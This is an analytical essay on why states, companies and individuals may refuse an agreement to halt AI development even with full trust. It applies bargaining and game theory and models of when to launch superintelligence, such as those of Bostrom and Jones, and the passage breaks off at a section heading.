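# Coordinating on AI with actors whose preferences cannot be reconciled

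## The problem, and what makes preferences irreconcilable

Most proposals to slow or stop the development of advanced AI call for an agreement among the states and companies able to build it. Supporters want to avoid catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) on the way to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field). The simplest proposal is a halt, in which the parties agree to stop developing more capable AI or to delay it for a long time. Without an agreement, competitive development continues in a race. Much of the debate is about trust, particularly how each party could know that the others had stopped. A separate difficulty arises if a party would refuse even a halt that everyone was certain to keep, because it prefers its prospects in the race. Political scientists who study war and arms control have developed ways to tell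 these two difficulties apart.

Three negotiators considering an agreement to halt AI development could all accept that a race carries a 30% chance of human extinction, trust every other signatory completely, and still refuse to sign. The first is dying of an incurable disease. She thinks superintelligence might cure it, so a thirty-year halt means certain death for her, while a race gives her some chance of living (the philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled the timing of this gamble). The second would rather see the world end than live under his country's rival, an extreme case of what models of AI races call enmity. The third is a successionist, someone who thinks it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, and she wants it to happen.

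### Whose refusal matters

Few real parties are so pure. They are states, above all the United States and China; companies that train the most capable models; and publics, which can reward or punish governments for the agreements they sign. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two countries agreed to that dialogue in September 2026. These groups can want quite different things, even within one country. A philosophy teacher's 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, cites a Pew survey from February of that year in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more, according to the same post, but their companies are still building AI.

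Whether a refusal matters depends on what the refuser can do. A halt loses very little if a country with no AI industry stays out. But if a country or company that can build superintelligence by itself keeps going, everybody bears the risk of catastrophe, including those who stopped. Those who stopped also face losing to the holdout, which gives them a reason to start again. A party is *required* if the arrangement would fail without it.

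At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The United States, a required party, therefore appears to be an unwilling actor, meaning one that refuses a proposed agreement for whatever reason. Its reason is unclear, but Trump may simply think the danger is small, since he called the technology "almost completely good" in the same speech.

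### When a deal exists

A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes, including gambles between outcomes. A *belief* is an estimate of how likely something is. An *outside option* is what a party expects to get if it refuses the agreement, and it depends on both, since a party has to guess what would follow its refusal and then judge how much it would like that. The *zone of agreement* is the set of feasible deals that every required party prefers to its outside option. Writing u_i(x) for the value that party i puts on outcome x, and d_i for the value of its outside option, a deal exists only if there is some feasible x for which

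u_i(x) > d_i for every required party i.

Here is an example with two parties. All the numbers are illustrative, and refusal by either party leads to a race.

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Race (the outside option) | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Halt | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Halt, with a concession from A to B | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A wants the plain halt, but B refuses it because the halt gives B 0.40 and its outside option gives it 0.55. Suppose A adds a concession, perhaps money or a share in some technology, that costs A 0.15 and is worth 0.20 to B. A's payoff falls to 0.55 and B's rises to 0.60. Both now do better than their outside options, so both accept. Any concession that cost A less than 0.20 and was worth more than 0.15 to B would also have worked. If A had nothing that B valued at more than 0.10, no offer would have worked.

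Each party has its own scale, on which 0 is the worst outcome it is considering and 1 is the best. If a halt is worth 0.70 to A, then A is indifferent between the halt and a gamble with a 70% chance of its best outcome and a 30% chance of its worst. A's 0.15 can't be meaningfully compared with B's 0.20, because multiplying all of B's numbers by ten would make the concession worth 2 instead of 0.20 without changing any of B's choices. The deal works because each party ends up above its own outside option, and the table does not show that B gains more than A loses.

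B's value of 0.55 for a race combines what B wants with what B thinks will happen. Suppose a race ends either in safe superintelligence, which B values at 1, or in catastrophe, which B values at 0. Then a value of 0.55 means that B puts the chance of catastrophe at 45%. If good evidence convinces B that the chance is really 70%, the value of the race drops to 0.30, below the 0.40 that B gets from a halt. B then signs without conceding anything, because only B's estimate of the risk has changed. Another party, C, values safe superintelligence and catastrophe as B does but values a halt at only 0.05, because C expects to be dead before it ends. C can accept the 70% figure and still refuse, because the obstacle is how little C values a halt, not what C believes about the risk. Only a risk above 95% would change C's mind.

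*Irreconcilable preferences* are preferences that leave the zone of agreement empty even when the parties share the same facts and can trust each other to comply. Whether the zone is empty depends on which deals are feasible. C's preference is irreconcilable with a halt if no feasible deal would benefit C within C's lifetime, but it may become easy to accommodate if somebody finds a treatment that does not need superintelligence.

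Refusal does not always lead to a race. If the others would halt anyway, a refuser might expect to build alone and unopposed, which would be a better outside option than the one in the table. B may then not be satisfied by a deal it would have accepted to avoid a race.

### Obstacles that trust or information would remove

Many negotiations fail even though a zone of agreement exists. Fearon (1995) explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He started with the puzzle of why two rational governments would fight, since war is expensive for both and they should be able to find a settlement both prefer. In his example, two players are dividing 100 dollars. Either can go to war, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so both prefer any split from 31–69 to 69–31.

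More generally, let the stake run from 0 to 1, let p be the chance that A would win a war, and let c_A and c_B be what the war would cost each side. If both sides are indifferent to risk, A will accept any share above p − c_A, and B will accept any settlement that leaves A with less than p + c_B. These limits are c_A + c_B apart, so the costs of war create the room for a deal, and higher costs create more room.

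Governments still fight, and Fearon offers three explanations. One is that governments have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Each knows more than its opponent about its own strength and resolve, and each gains by exaggerating them. In the dollar example, if both players feel sure of winning, both value war at 80 dollars, and no split of 100 dollars can give both of them 80. Acceptable splits still exist, because there is only one true probability of victory, but the players cannot see them. Asking a government whether it is ready to fight does not help much, because any government would say yes if that won it a better offer. In Fearon's example from July 1914, Russia warned Berlin that it would not tolerate threats against Serbia, and German leaders dismissed the warning as the bluster they had expected.

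AI capabilities may be harder for rivals to assess than armies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's framework to AI, observes that a rival can estimate the capacity of data centres from satellite pictures but can hardly tell from afar what algorithms are running in them, especially when developers keep their best models for internal use.

Another obstacle is the inability to commit. Fearon describes two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight face to face. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep a truce, and they cannot learn to cooperate from experience, because whoever trusts wrongly dies. The essay on AI and war considers this the more serious of the two problems for superintelligence. Its guess is that a country that reached it alone would be more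 than 50% likely to gain a decisive advantage, after which nobody could hold the country to its earlier treaties. Yet on this account, its rivals would gladly accept a share of the resulting wealth over a nuclear war. The two sides' preferences are reconcilable, because a credible guarantee of that share would settle the matter.

Fearon finds the last obstacle, indivisible stakes, the least convincing. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but governments can usually pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families seem to have avoided wars by allotting construction contracts through lotteries. When leaders call an issue indivisible, he suspects that domestic politics has ruled out the compromises. Nobody in 1870 seems to have proposed that the two candidates for the Spanish throne alternate. Indivisible stakes are harder to distinguish from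 irreconcilable preferences than the other obstacles are, because a truly indivisible stake can also leave the zone of agreement empty. One way to tell them apart is to offer the missing options, such as money or a coin toss. The obstacle was the indivisible stake if the parties accept, and their preferences if they refuse.

### Three games, and what trust can do in each

Game theorists draw the same distinction with tables. Each of two parties can pause or race, and the numbers rank the four results for each party from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with party A's rank listed first. The rankings for the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt come from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides (2023). The deadlock table uses the ordering in Stanford University's *Other Dilemmas*, a web page that gives failed arms control talks as its example.

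| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

| Deadlock | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects are held in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. In the stag hunt, all the hunters eat well if everyone holds his place, but a hunter who fears that the others will wander off does better to chase a rabbit. In deadlock, each party prefers a race to mutual restraint, so they race, and none would be better off if they all stopped.

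Suppose an inspector with perfect instruments and full powers could guarantee that A and B do the same thing, whichever it is. That leaves only two cells in each table, both pausing and both racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if both pause and 2 if both race, so both would hire the inspector. They need her powers as well as her instruments, because each would still cheat if it could. In the stag hunt, the payoffs are 4 and 2, and her instruments alone would be enough, because neither side wants to race if it knows the other is pausing. In deadlock, the payoffs are 2 and 3, so neither side would hire her.

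It takes only one party to produce this result. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, counts a game as deadlock if at least one actor prefers mutual defection (here, both racing) to mutual cooperation (both pausing), and he thinks the word "cooperation" has no meaning in such a case. Repetition is no cure either. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, cheating today costs a party the other side's cooperation tomorrow, and that can be enough to keep both honest. But parties in deadlock do not want the cooperation that they stand to lose. (Even in the prisoner's dilemma, Oye points out, repetition helps only if the payoffs stay much the same from one round to the next, and a race that ends with one side holding superintelligence may not have a next round.)

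The post mentioned earlier uses a simple model to work out which of the three games describes AI. If neither side builds, each gets 0. Winning with a safe system is worth W, losing to a rival's safe system is worth −W, and the two sides are equally likely to win if both race. If either or both build, there is a probability q of doom, which is worth D to everyone, where D is negative. A side that builds while the other pauses then expects (1 − q)W + qD. If that is more than 0, each side wants to build even when the other has stopped, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than 0, the game is a stag hunt. The switch comes at q = W/(W + |D|). Suppose, for illustration, that W is 1 and D is −9, so the switch comes at 10%. At a 5% risk, building alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50, so a side gains by building while the other pauses. At 20% it is worth 0.80 − 1.80 = −1.00, so a side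 does better to pause if the other does.

It follows that people who take the danger as seriously as several heads of AI companies say they do should not call the race a prisoner's dilemma. By their own figures, it could well be a stag hunt, and a halt would need verification more than punishment. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fact that the race continues. Fearon thought it "farfetched" that a small number of states would fail to coordinate in a true stag hunt, since talking ought to be enough. If AI is a stag hunt, hidden algorithms may explain the failure to coordinate, or some of the players may have different payoffs.

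The model allows for deadlock. If the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, both sides prefer a race to a pause when the risk is low enough. With losing at −0.5 in the illustration above, that happens below about 2.7%. A side that expects to win can also prefer a race when its rival does not. For the three negotiators, deadlock doesn't depend on such narrow conditions, because they reject values that the model holds fixed. The model values a pause at 0 because nothing happens. For someone who is dying, however, a pause is itself the disaster. One reader of the post objected that, for an individual decision-maker, a fast route to superintelligence could be the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. A successionist may deny that D is negative at all, and so prefer racing at every level of risk.

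### Whether total deadlock is possible

Fearon and Oye seem to disagree about how common deadlock is. Oye passes on the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to suspect deadlock when you see conflict, before asking why states failed to act on a common interest. Wagner (1983) had argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Fearon, however, calls it a widespread mistake to think that rational states can face a situation with no agreement that both would prefer to war.

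Much of this disagreement comes from using two-by-two tables, which contain only one version of "both pause", with fixed terms. In the worked example, B preferred a race to the plain halt, so A and B were in deadlock over that proposal until one concession resolved it. Wagner's advice is sound for a given proposal, but preferences are irreconcilable only if there is a deadlock over every feasible proposal, which Fearon thinks rational states will hardly ever face.

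But his argument rests on three assumptions, which he states openly. Both sides must lose something from conflict, so neither may enjoy it for its own sake. Neither may be risk-seeking, so each must like a sure half of the stake at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. The stake must also be divisible, if only through payments or lotteries. Fearon finds these assumptions fairly undemanding for states disputing territory, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception on risk. For each assumption, it is not hard to describe people who would break it when the stake is AI.

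The successionist sees a benefit in what others count as the cost of a race, so her cost in Fearon's formula, c_B, is negative. Suppose p = 0.5 and c_A = 0.2, so that A insists on more than 0.3 of the stake. If c_B is −0.3, she will accept only settlements that leave A with less than 0.2, so no settlement satisfies both. The zone of agreement disappears once her benefit from the conflict exceeds A's cost.

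Compromise fails for the dying negotiator. If she has five years left and the others want a thirty-year halt, a fifteen-year compromise is worth no more to her than the full thirty. Tossing a coin over whether to halt halves her chance of living. Lecture notes from UC San Diego's *The Causes of War* add a fourth mechanism, the "costs of peace", to Fearon's three, and a halt that results in a signatory's death is an extreme example.

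A negotiator who dreads his rival's victory enough will refuse even a fair lottery for control of superintelligence. Suppose that only one side can control it, and the others offer him a fair draw with no risk of catastrophe. If his own side's victory is worth 1 to him, the rival's 0, and the end of the world e, the draw is worth 0.5. A race with probability q of catastrophe, and otherwise equal chances, is worth qe + (1 − q)/2. He prefers the race if e is more than 0.5, however large or small the risk. If e is 0.3, he still takes the draw, even though he would rather the world end than the rival win.

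## Accepting catastrophic risk for a chance to escape death

The dying negotiator's reasoning applies to everyone else too, only less urgently. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out when people alive today should want superintelligence if they want long, good lives. He compares AI development to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who could die on the operating table but has only months to live without the operation. He thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which other writers have used. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any single day is small, but it accumulates. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now alive is on course to die within decades.

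Bostrom takes a *person-affecting view*, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, human extinction is bad because it kills some eight billion people, and preventing later generations from existing does not make it worse. He leaves the view that does count those generations to later work, and warns that deciding which date is best all things considered would require including other important factors. In his models, a catastrophe kills everyone.

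### The 97% threshold

The simplest model allows two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never to launch it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. A safe superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

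(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The threshold is so high because surviving superintelligence would give people 35 times as many years as they could otherwise expect. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%. It would be 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now.

Some critics thought Bostrom found a 97% risk acceptable. He replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%. It leaves out much, including who gains, who loses, and whether the thousandth year of a life is worth as much as the fiftieth. The model also compares launching with never launching, an option hardly anyone proposes. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,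 seem to want superintelligence eventually.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, people can delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. Until a safe launch, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting the first year cuts the risk by five percentage points. It also adds a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that had a 50% chance of going well, a loss of 1.25 points, so waiting is worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 19%, another year of waiting gains only 1.9 points and loses about 2.0 (2.5% of 81%), so launching is better.

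Bostrom's formula for the best date can be rearranged to give the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a safe launch, and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk (0.105 when the risk falls by 10% a year). The *risk threshold* p* is the highest probability of catastrophe at which an actor still prefers launching to waiting. A person who would accept a 97% risk if the alternative were never launching would accept only a 19% risk if the alternative were another year of research.

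Starting from 50%, the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. Faster research shortens the wait, to 3.9 years if the risk halves every year. Very slow research also shortens it, because waiting then reduces the risk so little. In the model, launching immediately is best at a 50% risk if progress is 1% a year, and even at a 95% risk if there is no progress.

The table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for three starting points. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

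| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Later years count for less (3% discount rate) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life is twice as good after a safe launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Extra years bring diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

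Discounting means caring less about a benefit simply because it comes later. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about as much as 33 years without discounting, and 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, and the threshold in the now-or-never model drops from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on caring as much about a year of life in the distant future as about next year. Discounting can also favor an earlier launch if life afterward would be much better, because impatient people dislike waiting for it.

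Diminishing returns to extra years of life make people more cautious. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, although the expected number of years is the same. Using estimates from health economics, he makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, so a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. This lengthens all three waits in the table, though they remain far shorter than the thirty-year halt that the dying negotiator was asked to sign. With this adjustment, the optimal wait in Bostrom's model exceeds thirty years only when the risk starts at 80% or higher and falls by 1% a year or less.

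### A short pause at the end

Bostrom argues that the best time for a pause is after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives but before anyone deploys it widely, though he does not define AGI precisely. Researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. He assumes that this reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, then 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. If AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then, the best pause lasts about nine months when today's risk is 20%, and 1.3 years when it is 50%.

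The same assumptions favour hurrying towards AGI. In the 50% case, a decision-maker who could speed up development would do best to reach AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The result depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, whose size he chose by judgement.

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when AGI arrives, but safety tests give some indication. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they go badly. With AGI five years away and safety improving by 10% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to about 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

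A party with these preferences would therefore usually refuse a thirty-year halt, but it might well accept a pause of a year or two if the pause came late and the party believed it would end. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they will always have their own reasons to delay the launch by a few more decades. An older person asked to sign could like the stated terms of a short pause and still reject it for fear that it would not end, which is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described.

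### Why the old and the young disagree

Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5% (the numbers are illustrative). Launching now gives everyone a 0.80 chance of reaching a safe launch. Someone with a 0.1% yearly chance of dying has a 99% chance of living through the delay, so waiting gives her a chance of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. Someone with a 10% yearly chance of dying has only about a 37% chance of living through it, so waiting gives him 0.37 × 0.95, or about 0.35. (This treats death as a continuous hazard, as Bostrom does. A separate one-in-ten chance each year would give 0.33.) The calculation ignores the years each of them lives while waiting.

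Both of them accept the same estimate of the risk and trust the delay to end on time. She still loses 0.14 if the launch happens now, and he loses 0.45 if it is delayed. In this example, launching now is better for people whose death rate is above about 1.7% a year. Bostrom's formula gives a similar spread. If safety improves by 10% a year, the risk threshold is about 8% for someone with a 1% yearly death rate and 48% for someone with a 10% rate.

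People who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, so Bostrom also expects them to want an earlier date than people who are comfortable and secure. People in poor countries have less reason to wait, since he finds that they have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. A government that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner.

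Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view, which holds that people over seventy have already had a full life and should not set the pace for everyone else. He agrees that this view would make the best date significantly later, but argues that a safe superintelligence might remove much of what makes old age unattractive, such as illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the time they have, but weaker evidence that they would risk it, since people who won't trade two months for good health may not accept a 20% chance of dying at once.

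The model probably overstates how urgent a launch is for humanity as a whole. Bostrom gives his average person a 2.5% annual death rate from the first year, whereas real death rates are low in youth and climb later. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. The death rate matters a great deal for short delays. In the ten-year example, a person with a 2.5% rate does better with an immediate launch (0.80) than by waiting (0.74), but a person with a 1% rate does better by waiting (0.86). Using 1% in the timing formula lengthens the 9.4-year wait in the table to roughly 17 years. The case for speed is strongest for the minority of people who are close to death.

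### Anti-ageing therapies

Effective anti-ageing therapies would weaken the case for launching AGI quickly, even for the old, and Bostrom finds that they could considerably lengthen the optimal delay. People would only need to be confident that the treatment was coming. Bostrom suggests that if they expected age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long. Their risk of dying during those 50 years of safety research would be the same as the risk they now run in less than ten.

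The effect is smaller when people discount the future heavily. In one scenario, where AGI is available today with an 80% risk, the best pause is 6.3 years. If death rates dropped immediately to the level expected after a safe launch, the best pause would grow to 18 years at a 3% discount rate and about 34 years at 1.5%.

One reader complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely life-extending therapies are. The complaint seems fair, since his main tables assume that death rates stay constant until launch. When others raised longevity medicine and cryonics (preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them), Bostrom agreed that progress in either would lengthen the optimal delay before launch. But he said that longevity research has moved slowly and that very few people sign up for cryonics, even though current methods may already be good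 enough. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medicine, which he considers another reason to pause late. Supporters of a halt could also offer funding for longevity research or brain preservation in exchange for delay.

### Extra years and extra income

The economist Charles Jones asked a similar question about prosperity in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the 2023 working paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year that society uses advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up". A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. The 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society keeps using AI. As people grow richer, they value their lives more, and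 they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How long society should use the AI depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. Society should use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be, even with infinite wealth. Society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of about 4%. When γ is 3, the acceptable risk is about 2%. If each year of use carries a 2% risk instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all in any of the three cases.

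Jones finds an exception if AI also lowers death rates. A rich person gets little from more income, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. He says that gains in lifespan are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. In *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he explains that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more".

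Bostrom's high risk thresholds and Jones's low ones are compatible because the two weigh different benefits. For Bostrom, the benefit is mostly extra years of life, and he assumes that the value of each added year declines only gently. In Jones's basic model, it is extra income, whose added value can decline very fast as people get richer. Jones also finds that AI which lowers mortality can justify large risks even when society gives the distant future a lot of weight. Both expect the poor to accept more risk than the rich. A pause can be part of the best choice in Jones's framework too. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), initially missed such cases because of a coding error, which he corrected in August 2025.

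For a negotiator, this means that a promise of great wealth should not persuade a comfortable and fairly cautious public to run a large risk of extinction, but a credible promise of much longer life might.

### Future generations and families

Bostrom told critics that the implications of the person-affecting view are worth working out because it may be one component of a more plausible view, but he does not claim that it is correct. His results are sensitive to this assumption. One reader altered the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that change lengthens the best delay before launch from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and reduces the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

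Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the risk can also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. In that case, a plan to kill 97% of people for certain and give the rest 1,400 years each scores the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the plan monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of humanity differently from letting technology proceed. He added that some people care about unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. These replies give reasons to think the massacre is worse than the gamble, but they do little to show that the gamble is good.

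Critics also said that a view indifferent to extinction is no basis for public policy, because ordinary people do care about the future of humanity. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on present citizens than on distant generations, and often leave those generations with debts. One critic accepted this but pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity ends. The critic's argument is stronger, because in the altered model even a modest concern for later generations changes the date a lot.

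Love for family can change a dying person's choice, but it doesn't always. The person-affecting view counts children and grandchildren who are already alive, and Bostrom accepts that a grandmother might want a delay for her grandchildren's sake. But they might want to hurry for hers, and he guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out. In the ten-year example, a grandfather with a 10% death rate loses 0.45 by waiting, and each grandchild with a 0.1% death rate gains 0.14. If he cared about each of them as much as about himself, he would need at least four grandchildren to prefer the delay.

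These sums count only how long and how well people live. Another critic objected that people also want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these wishes, but his models do not include them.

### Risk without consent

A heart patient chooses surgery for himself, but a launch imposes the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it. This is one of the mathematician Olle Häggström's main complaints in *Full speed ahead!*. He concedes that requiring literally everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, and Häggström calls the omission a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset".

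He also doubts that people have the preferences in the model. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would swear in disbelief rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, though it fits the Pew survey in which only 2% of Americans thought AI was advancing too slowly. Some of those people may simply not believe that AI could let them live to 1,000.

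Supporters of speed can also argue from consent, since a halt is imposed on people who refuse it, and some of them will die waiting. One participant in the online debate compared a government that blocks medical progress to a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. Another answered that failing to provide a cure is not the same as causing a death, and that the disease is to blame. Anyone who accepts that distinction will think a launch needs consent more than a delay does, but the dying negotiator is unlikely to accept the distinction.

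Häggström's remaining charge is that the paper is a "motte-and-bailey", in which Bostrom promotes the bold claim that the world should hurry, then retreats under criticism to the modest claim that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. Bostrom does state his assumptions, and he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But the surgery analogy and the slogan about the harbour are easier to remember than these qualifications. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Häggström particularly feared that the paper would encourage the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

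### Whether superintelligence would bring long life

All of this assumes that a safe superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives, and would do so for everyone. Readers questioned both points, arguing that the treatments might not work or might arrive slowly, and that whoever controlled the system might keep them for a few. When discussing AI just short of AGI, Bostrom notes that new medicines need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world, but in his models death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds.

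Suppose a safe launch has only a 10% chance of giving a person 1,400 years, and otherwise she gets the usual 40 (again, the numbers are illustrative). Without discounting, the now-or-never threshold falls only from 97% to 77%, because even a small chance of so many years is worth a lot. With a 3% discount rate, it falls from 44% to about 7%. A person who discounts the future in the ordinary way and doubts the promised life extension therefore has little reason to run a large risk.

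One reader argued that a superintelligence obedient to a few powerful people could leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which many would consider worse than death. Bostrom's models exclude this possibility because they assign a value of zero to everything after a failed launch. Including it would lower every threshold.

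## Preferring annihilation to a rival's victory

A negotiator who would rather see the world end than live under his country's rival is also driven by fear of permanent servitude. During the Cold War, people with this attitude said "better dead than red". They were choosing between annihilation and the enemy's victory, but a halt that both sides keep to leads to neither. Neither side wins, and the rival remains a great power without conquering anyone.

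Whether the negotiator can accept that depends on his motive. He may dread his own side's defeat, or he may want the rival's defeat. These motives are hard to tell apart in a race, because winning satisfies both. A halt satisfies only the first, because it protects each side from the other.

### Fear of losing and the wish to see the rival lose

Suppose three governments face the same rival (the numbers are illustrative). Each values its own victory at 1 and catastrophe at 0. A race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe and a 35% chance of victory for each side.

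| Government | Value of a halt | Value of the rival's victory | Value of a race | Accepts a halt if the chance that the rival cheats its way to victory is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful | 0.6 | −1 | 0 | below 37.5% |
| Relaxed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.49 | below 55% |
| Hostile | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.49 | (refuses at any level) |

For the fearful government, a race is worth 0.35 × 1 + 0.35 × (−1) = 0. If the rival has a probability c of cheating its way to victory, a halt is worth 0.6(1 − c) − c, or 0.6 − 1.6c, which is positive if c is below 37.5%. The relaxed government could tolerate losing, so for it a race is worth 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.49 and a halt is worth 0.6 − 0.2c. The hostile government differs from the relaxed one only in valuing a halt at 0.4, because a halt leaves the rival undefeated.

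Of the three governments, only the fearful one prefers annihilation to the rival's victory, and it signs the halt agreement. The hostile government strongly prefers losing to annihilation, yet it refuses to sign even if inspectors can guarantee that nobody will cheat. Inspections make no difference to it because it gets 0.4 whether the rival keeps the halt or breaks it and wins.

Dread of defeat makes a government more demanding about verification, but only up to a point. If the rival's victory is worth −9 instead of −1, the race is worth −2.8, and the highest tolerable chance of cheating falls only from 37.5% to 35.4%. The limit never drops below 35%, the rival's chance of winning the race, because even a government that cares only about avoiding defeat will choose whichever option makes defeat less likely.

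A lead in the race is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the fearful government expects to win nine out of ten races that don't end in catastrophe. A race is worth 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.56 to it, so it will accept a halt only if the chance of losing to a cheat is no more than 2.5%. The relaxed government, given the same lead, values a race at about 0.66 and refuses any halt. Dread of defeat helps the agreement here because it makes the fearful government care about even a small chance of losing the race.

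Dread also explains how the negotiator could turn down a fair draw for control of superintelligence and still agree to a halt. The draw always produces a winner, and half the time that winner is the rival. If the rival's victory is worth −2 to the negotiator, the draw is worth −0.5 and the race −0.35, so he prefers the race to the draw. But he prefers a halt to either, provided that the chance of the rival winning by cheating is below about 36.5%.

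Terms the hostile government would accept are much harder to find. Money or technology may not satisfy it, because it wants its rival to be weaker, and the rival has to sign the same agreement.

### Sidney Hook and Bertrand Russell

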